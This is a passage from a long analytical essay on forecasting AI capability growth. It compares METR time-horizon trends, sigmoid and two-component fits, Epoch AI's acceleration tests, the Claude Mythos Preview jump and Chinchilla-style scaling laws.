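Most of these alternatives lower recent horizons more than older ones, so they bend the end of the line downward. A cut of 40 percent is about three-quarters of a doubling, and an S-curve at its inflection point is only one doubling below the exponential. METR's choice of method can therefore create or remove most of the signal of an inflection point. ErnestScribbler found that uncertain human timings barely change the doubling time, but that result concerns the slope of the whole line, and an inflection point would show up first in the last few models.

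The 50% and 80% horizons can also suggest different trends. In METR's data file as of October 2026, reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), or 1.3 doublings. On the same test runs, the 80% horizon rose from about 49 to 70 minutes, or half a doubling. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, thought the 80% chart had returned to an older, slower trend, and some suspected that noise had raised the 50% result. The apparent slowdown disappeared when Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80% success, more than three times the value for Opus 4.6.

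In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. The author still stands by the core results.

### A sigmoid through fifteen models

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from METR with METR's own data. They took 15 models that were state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

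h = γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2)

where h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and the timing, and σ is again the logistic function. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had fitted a sigmoid in an appendix to its 2025 study and found an inflection point far in the future.

The paper reports a mean squared error of 27.37 for this sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid unfairly because it scores both curves by their squared errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise those errors, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

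When a curve is fitted in minutes, the strongest models dominate the squared error. METR's original estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 173 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10 percent adds about 300 to the total. The original estimate for the first GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, so a curve that predicts zero minutes for GPT-4 adds only 29. On a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same for both models. The sigmoid's shape therefore depends mainly on the five models from 2025, while METR's exponential has to fit all the years since 2019. A forecaster might reasonably care most about recent models, but then the exponential should be fitted in minutes too. The sigmoid also has three adjustable constants and the exponential has two, which gives the sigmoid an advantage on the data used to fit them.

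The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but its inflection date of 6 June 2025 allows a rough estimate, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original figures put OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, at 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, at 109 minutes. A curve that passes near both is at about 100 minutes on 6 June, so its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

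Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in the same month as the last model in the fit. METR added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with an estimate of 289 minutes on the original tasks. That estimate was above the ceiling, but its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to rule out a value below it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is also above the ceiling. Mythos Preview is estimated at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is nearly five times the ceiling.

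The change of task set explains only part of this gap. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 310 minutes (just over five hours), which is still just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 and less than a third of the figure for Mythos Preview. The gap is wider still in press accounts of METR's November update, which put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The claim that growth passed its inflection point in June 2025 does not fit these data.

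The original seven-month doubling time also gave an inaccurate forecast. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, it would have given roughly 500 minutes by the spring of 2026, while the 131-day doubling time would have given roughly 750. The second figure is closer to the 960 minutes or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview. The later models are evidence against a low ceiling, but they don't show that one constant rate has held since 2019.

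Ge and colleagues were careful about much of this. They say they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, because there are so few models, and that the comparison with METR is unfair because errors are counted differently. They call for using later data to judge which forecasts were more accurate. They also offer a second model, with separate S-curves for basic ability and for reasoning. It puts the inflection point later, in June 2026, and the single-sigmoid test does not address that date.

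The paper's title became more assertive as this evidence arrived. The February 2026 preprint's title asked whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially and offered "a competing hypothesis". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed, doesn't mention Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, and adds a call for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

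### Four shapes with the same fit

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, avoids several of these problems by estimating the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time together. METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. The reanalysis uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it with the data. It also allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

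The author fitted four curves for the growth of ability to Time Horizon 1.1 data up to GPT-5.2. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponential time horizon. The quadratic curve is superexponential, the power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and the saturating curve has a ceiling. When each curve was scored on how well it predicted a result left out of the fit, the scores differed by at most about six points. The author considers the four fits equally good, but their forecasts differed by years. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches two lengths, with 95% intervals.

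| Growth of ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

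The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, which has used it as a threshold for an AI that can fully automate programming. The dates at which the first three shapes reach that threshold span two and a half years. The saturating curve levels off before reaching either threshold.

Each formula also limits what can be learned from the data. The fitted power law favored growth faster than exponential, and within that model the author found no support for slower growth. But the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, predicted the results equally well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data provided almost no information about it. When the data don't favor one shape over another, a forecast mostly reflects what the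 forecaster believed beforehand.

METR's staff welcomed the work but questioned parts of it. One researcher pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. The author then refitted all four shapes to the full data, and the scores came even closer together, within about three points. Every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible kink near the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Older data rule out some curves, but they provide little evidence about a ceiling that no model has yet approached.

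The sharper disagreement was over the 80% horizon. The reanalysis distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, which lowers the average success rate. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. The author had claimed that METR measured only typical tasks and so overstated the horizon about tenfold. METR's staff replied that their curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, including the hard ones, and the author withdrew the claim about what METR measures.

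Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. These disputes matter a great deal for deciding which work to give an AI model today, but less for the shape of the curve. The author put the effect on forecast dates at about a year at most, although the straight-line forecast for one-month tasks moved by twenty months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

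### The record of turning-point forecasts

If the data can't identify the curve, the record of similar forecasts in other fields might help. Astral Codex Ten has a mock hall of fame for mistaken forecasts of a slowdown, with the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues in first place. Second is the yearly World Energy Outlook, which repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off, though they continued to grow at a similar rate. Third are United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline easing when it had not.

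These examples show that experts can predict a turning point too early many years in a row. Alexander chose them to illustrate that mistake, so they can't be used to estimate how often trends continue. Growth did level off in two of his other examples, epidemics and the air speed record. The air speed record rose through several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits, and has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976.

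Alexander's rule of thumb, which he calls Lindy's Law, assumes that we are observing a trend at a random point in its life. If the trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within another s years is s/(T + s). Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, so the rule gives a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance that it ends within two years and a 50 percent chance that it ends within seven.

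However, Alexander applies the rule to the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling times suggest that this last happened around 2024. In early 2026, T would then be about two years, which raises the chance of another change within two years from 22 to 50 percent. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the next one could be a further acceleration.

The assumption of a random moment is doubtful too, as an epidemic shows. Suppose a disease starts with one case in a city of a million people, cases double every three days, and everyone is eventually infected. The inflection point comes on day 60. On day 20, with about 100 cases, the rule predicts 20 more days until the inflection point, but there are 40. On day 40, with about 1 percent of the city infected, it predicts 40 more days, but there are 20. On day 50, it predicts 50, but there are 10. People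 are most likely to ask about a trend once it has become large, which is when the rule overestimates the time left. Knowing the population allows a much better estimate. On day 40, cases can double fewer than seven more times before reaching a million, which gives 20 days without any curve-fitting.

The best forecasts of a slowdown in AI try to use that kind of knowledge. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the fast growth since 2024 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which had started as a small part of developers' spending on compute. Once it became a large part, companies could no longer expand it much faster than their total compute, so the doubling time would probably return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Early evidence didn't show this slowdown, since METR's 50% horizon more than tripled in about five months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. METR's measurements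 then passed 16 hours, above which it considers the Time Horizon 1.1 suite unreliable, so that suite could no longer test the forecast. The forecast still has until the end of 2027 to come true.

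## Successive methods and the speed-up since 2024

Developers have improved language models with a series of methods, including larger pretraining runs and, since 2024, reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gains from any one method may follow an S-curve, but total ability can keep growing exponentially if new methods start producing gains as older ones level off.

### How S-curves can combine into an exponential

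Suppose methods A, B and C each eventually multiply a model's ability by eight. A reaches half its full effect in year 2, B in year 5 and C in year 8. In year t, each method multiplies ability by 1 + 7·σ(1.5(t - c)), where c is the method's halfway year and σ is the logistic function. This factor is close to 1 well before year c. The table shows the three factors and their product.

| Year | A | B | C | Total ability | Growth over previous year |
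|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.9 times |
| 4 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 38.4 | 2.2 times |
| 6 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 71.5 | 1.9 times |
| 7 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 140 | 2.0 times |
| 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 285 | 2.0 times |
| 9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 429 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 491 | 1.1 times |

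Up to year 8, ability roughly doubles every year. On a logarithmic chart this would look like an almost straight line with slight waves, and measurement errors as large as METR's would hide the waves. Annual growth then falls to 50 percent in year 9 and 14 percent in year 10, because no fourth method has begun to grow quickly. An analyst with only the totals up to year 8 would have no warning of the slowdown.

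The exponential would continue only if a fourth method reached its halfway point around year 11 and again multiplied ability by eight. If later methods only quadrupled ability, growth would eventually slow from 100 percent a year to about 59 percent. If eightfold methods arrived every two years instead of every three, growth would rise to about 183 percent a year, and observers would report an acceleration.

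The methods also have to multiply each other's effects. If each one instead added eight units of ability, the total would grow linearly, by eight units every three years. Additive gains can produce exponential growth only if each method contributes several times as much as the one before.

### The two-component model

Ge and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the same METR data as their single sigmoid, whose ceiling later models passed. One component is base ability, which comes from model size, training text and every other part of training except reasoning. The other is reasoning ability. The 50% time horizon h of a reasoning model released on date d is

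h = γ1·b(d)·(1 + γ2·r(d))

where b and r are logistic curves for base and reasoning ability, and the constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. In the best fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026.

The researchers also tried exponential and flexible piecewise curves for b and r. The logistic version had a typical error of about 14 minutes, compared with 23 for the flexible curves and 54 for the exponentials, but these errors were measured only on the models used in the fit. The researchers think base ability grew exponentially until larger models became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept the trend going. They expect a plateau unless another breakthrough of the same size follows.

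The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler case, the product of several identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially at the combined rate of all the curves. It then grows more slowly each time another curve passes its inflection point. By the last inflection point, the product has reached at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple after that.

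For example, if three curves each have a growth rate of 1 and their inflection points are four time units apart, their product doubles about 16 times in the four units before the first inflection point, 11.5 times between the first and second, 6 times between the second and third, and once in the four units after the third.

The percentage growth rate of a product of logistic curves falls from the start, however the curves are spaced, because each curve's growth rate always falls and the growth rates of multiplied quantities add. The theorem's product therefore cannot reproduce the shortening of METR's doubling times around 2024. The fitted model can, because its bracket includes a 1. Until reasoning exists, the bracket leaves base ability unchanged, and as reasoning takes off, the bracket raises the growth rate. In the theorem, a method that has not yet taken off keeps the whole product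 close to zero.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The METR data contain almost no information about when base ability slowed. The last model without reasoning training in the fit is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed inflection point. After that, Ge and colleagues observe only the product of base ability and reasoning, so a strong base with modest reasoning would fit as well as a weak base with strong reasoning. The reasoning curve depends on seven models, all released at least six months before the curve's inflection point.

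They call the assumption of multiplication critical to their theory and say that validating it still requires substantial work. ECI scores allow a partial check. About five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so if reasoning multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, it should add the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. The scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 include three Chinese models that each have a version with reasoning and one without, built on the same base.

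| Base model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (both July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) and K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The gains are similar, at a little over one doubling each, which is consistent with multiplication. But if reasoning was still climbing steeply towards an inflection point in 2026, the gain should have grown during 2025, and it did not. The evidence for both conclusions is weak, because the margins of error are several points wide and the base models are fairly similar in strength. Developers had also begun using more reinforcement learning on the versions without reasoning, which would shrink the difference.

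Later models provide a rough test of the forecast. The two-component curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives a time horizon of about six hours on that date. The reasoning component would then be just past halfway, so the ceiling would be at most a little over twice as high, or about 13 hours. The ceiling would be about 20 hours on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks if it rose by 55 percent, as GPT-5's horizon did.

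Mythos Preview's 16 hours or more is compatible with that ceiling, but press accounts give GPT-6 Astra a figure of a working week, about twice the ceiling. If the Astra figure is right, either the model's ceiling is too low or another method has arrived. Outsiders have trouble telling which. Ge and colleagues say that unpublished improvements may have contributed to recent progress, and that they lack the information to divide that progress into finer components.

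### The plateau claim of 2024

The belief that base ability had stalled was widespread more than a year before Ge and colleagues modelled it. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk that December, he said pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it would be the company's last model without a chain of thought.

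GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, had scored 142.7. A developer deciding what to fund next could reasonably conclude that pretraining still worked but was a worse investment than training models to reason.

The flattest stretch in the data had come earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the record had risen only to 126.5. Over the following year, models without reasoning gained another 11 points. The early scores have wide margins of error, and GPT-4 may have been unusually strong for its time. The later gains also don't isolate the effect of pretraining, since developers improved their data and fine-tuning too. Still, the scores do not show base ability levelling off in late 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the perplexity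 figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show its pretraining improving over time.

AI progress as a whole continued despite the reports about Orion. Since September 2024, the ECI record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The line for reasoning models also started 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. That gap equals nearly nine months of progress at the older rate.

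### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had really sped up, using four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a line that could bend once. The other five were a curve whose slope rises slowly with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, the upward-bending curves represent superexponential growth on that measure.

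Epoch fitted each curve to the early models only, compared its forecasts with later models, then added the next model to the fit and repeated the process. The first fitting window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each window. This is a harder test than that of Ge and colleagues, who checked how well their curves matched known data.

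Epoch also checked whether the choice of models affected the results. It repeated the analysis with models that set a record on release, with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily series of the best score so far. One of the daily series filled the gaps between records with a straight line, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch also removed single models or short stretches of data to see how easily the ranking of the curves changed. The broad conclusions held throughout, although Epoch calls the ranking check approximate, not a formal statistical test.

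The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines fit best overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and one straight line fit it best.

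None of the eight candidates levels off at a ceiling. The test can therefore show that progress sped up, but it is not evidence against an S-curve that has yet to slow down. Fitting two separate lines also relies on hindsight. In June 2024, when the test on the ECI begins, there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to, so a forecaster could not have predicted the jump this way.

The date of the speed-up is also less certain than the speed-up itself. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI allowed the trend to bend at any date. It found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning models, so part of the speed-up may have come from ordinary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The data also can't separate the effects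 of several changes that, as Epoch AI's April 2026 report warns, happened within a few months of each other. Developers were using more compute to answer each question and more reinforcement learning, and models were starting to write out their reasoning.

### Beyond code and mathematics

The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, two fields where answers are easy to check and where the laboratories set out to improve their models. Epoch therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

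WeirdML V2 is an exception, although it also tests programming. Models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for such tight conditions. If so, the speed-up may not extend to all programming. But the index includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change of pace reliably.

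OpenAI's internal figures cover less tidy work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's original trend. But the series starts in 2026, so it can't show whether such work sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the tasks changed from month to month.

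The results also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Programming was the weakest of these three areas, so success probably depends on more than whether a computer can check the answer. A change to a company's live software has to work with a lot of existing code, which a benchmark problem usually doesn't. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar result from November 2026. Epoch gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

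### Mythos Preview: a step or a new slope

The most discussed sign of further acceleration since reasoning models arrived has been Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the new model gained about 8 points on the AECI, the company's internal index, in those two months. Earlier models took about six months to gain as much.

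Anthropic published two estimates of the change in slope, which differ in where the faster trend begins. If it begins with Opus 4.5, the rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The larger estimate depends on a single model and a gap of two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, that slope would have been about half as steep.

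Todd considers four explanations. Mythos Preview could be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. Anthropic could have increased its training compute by an amount it can't repeat. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, which would carry over to still longer ones. Or AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds catching up and a large training run the most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but withheld the details.

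The evidence about size is indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic trained it with about 10^27 FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures notes that this roughly matches the industry's long-run trend, though it may have been above Anthropic's own. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the larger size and the time elapsed, but regards the renewed ability to make models larger as a break in itself. If he is right, scaling up base models had been held back until hardware became cheaper or more plentiful. An S-curve that has flattened because of cost can start rising again, which the two-component model doesn't allow for.

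Epoch had not published an official ECI score for Mythos Preview when Todd wrote. He cites an outside estimate of about 161, converted from Anthropic's index, which he says is probably slightly too high. Epoch's September trend line gives 159.5 for the date Mythos Preview was announced. Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0, about 2.2 points below the line at the time. Of the 6-point rise between the two models, about 2.4 points match two months of progress at the trend rate, and 2.2 points made up Opus 4.6's shortfall. The remaining 1.5 points above the trend are less than the margin of error.

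The jump was larger in some fields than in others. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models in general are similarly uneven. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long tasks than Epoch's, which would help explain why the same model looked exceptional on Anthropic's index and ordinary on Epoch's.

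Anthropic's next releases did not continue the steep slope. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier AECI trend. It is weak evidence against a faster trend, because it came too soon to benefit from any help Mythos Preview gave researchers and was not meant to be Anthropic's strongest model. Claude Fable 5 is a better test, because Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with more safeguards. It was released on 9 June and scored 162.5 on the ECI, half a point above the trend line, although it was one of the 13 models used to draw that line.

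Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on about 8 percent of the tasks in another organisation's index, the older Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Opus 4.8 scored only about five points lower on the ECI, so such substitutions would probably make little difference, but an evaluator who counted refusals as failures could underestimate Fable 5 by more. No model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5's score in the rest of June, July or the first half of August. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored about two points below the trend. Through mid-August, the public scores fit a one-time jump better than a lasting change in the trend's slope.

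Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch's September line gives 168 for that date, with a 90 percent prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the interval. The record had risen at a rate of at least 27 points a year since Fable 5 and about 19 points a year since GPT-5 in August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in the earlier trend.

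This is stronger public evidence of a further acceleration than Mythos Preview was. But a week before the announcement, Epoch switched the index to a new statistical model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a way to get better-justified margins of error. The September line used the old method, so some of the gap could come from a change in the spacing of scores near the top of the scale. Refitting the whole series with the new method would remove that doubt. Distinguishing a one-off gain from a faster trend will take longer, because it depends on whether later models stay a constant distance above the old line or move further above it.

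## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

METR's chart can't be used to identify a ceiling in advance, so some forecasters start from the inputs to training instead. They use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error or score from the compute, parameters or data that went into it. Companies can plan these inputs ahead, and the best-known formula includes a limit on how far the error in predicting text can fall. But drawing conclusions about useful work from that limit takes several more assumptions.

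### The formula

A model's loss is its average error in predicting tokens, which are fragments of text. If the model gave a probability of p to the token that came next, its error on that token is -ln(p). Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity that OpenAI publishes for its base models.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. They recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 5.5 times as many parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) and only 1.8 times as much text.

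Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to limited training. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. The constants A and B set how large the two errors are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text.

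Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It did better on a wide range of tests than the older Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used one training schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look worse than necessary. Their law correctly described models trained their way, but another way of training gave better results.

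### What ten times the compute buys

When compute is split optimally between model size N and training text D, a 1 percent increase in either removes the same amount of loss. The two errors then stay in a fixed ratio, so the reducible loss is proportional to C^(-γ), where C is compute and γ = αβ/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.3392 and β at 0.2849, which makes γ 0.155. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives nearly the same value. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent, since 10^(-0.155) is 0.70.

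In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked these constants by reading the results of 240 training runs off the colours and positions of dots in one of the original charts. Their refit gives an α of 0.3478 and a β of 0.3658, which makes γ 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values.

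The difference between 30 and 34 percent is small, but the refit also raises the floor E from 1.69 to 1.82. The table shows what each set of constants predicts, starting from Chinchilla's compute of about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Compute | Loss, original constants | Reducible part | Loss, refitted constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.918 | 0.224 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 1.850 | 0.157 | 1.921 | 0.104 |
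| 100 times | 1.803 | 0.110 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 1.770 | 0.077 | 1.863 | 0.046 |

For a model with Chinchilla's compute, the original and refitted formulas differ by only 3 percent on the total loss but by 43 percent on the reducible loss, the part developers could still remove. At a hundred times that compute, the original formula predicts a loss below the refitted formula's floor. Halving the reducible loss takes 88 times the compute with the original constants and 49 times with the refitted ones. Even the refit leaves a standard error of 0.03 on the floor, about a fifth of the reducible loss that remained at Chinchilla's size. The data therefore determine the floor poorly, although it is what a forecaster looking for a limit to progress would most want to know.

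Hoffmann and colleagues also reported far too little uncertainty about how to split compute between model size and training text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow confidence interval would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed from the same chart that the interval should have been more than forty times wider. Both checks still supported the advice to increase model size and training text equally.

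Leaving out the floor altogether causes larger errors. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to small models from Pythia, an open family of language models, and extrapolated to the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for that model. Adding a floor cut the average prediction error from 22 percent to 6 percent for one version of the family and to 10 percent for the other.

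### Forecasting a large run from small ones

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with an irreducible term to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this law to predict, with high accuracy, the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

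Such forecasts help a company decide whether to pay for a large run and notice when something has gone wrong. They are much less useful to outsiders, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, and its chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers can see that the prediction was accurate but can't use the scaling law to forecast the next model.

Marin, an open project for training language models, has repeated the exercise in public. It registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP, based on runs that took 300 times less compute. The prediction was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. Because most of the loss is irreducible, even an error this small is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 10 percent with either set of Chinchilla constants.

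That is still an excellent result, but the largest training runs use about a thousand times as much compute as Delphi. Published scaling laws come from small or open models, while frontier companies fit their own laws to private data and methods. If results had begun to fall short of one of those private laws, the company would know long before outsiders saw it in benchmark scores.

### From compute to a date

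Scaling laws don't include time, so a forecaster has to add a growth rate for compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. Exponential growth in compute makes the reducible loss decay exponentially. With the original constants, the loss falls by 19 percent a year if methods don't improve, and by 32 percent a year if better methods are counted as extra compute.

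The effect on ability depends on how ability is linked to loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula for a test score:

score = a·σ(b·(L - l0)) + c

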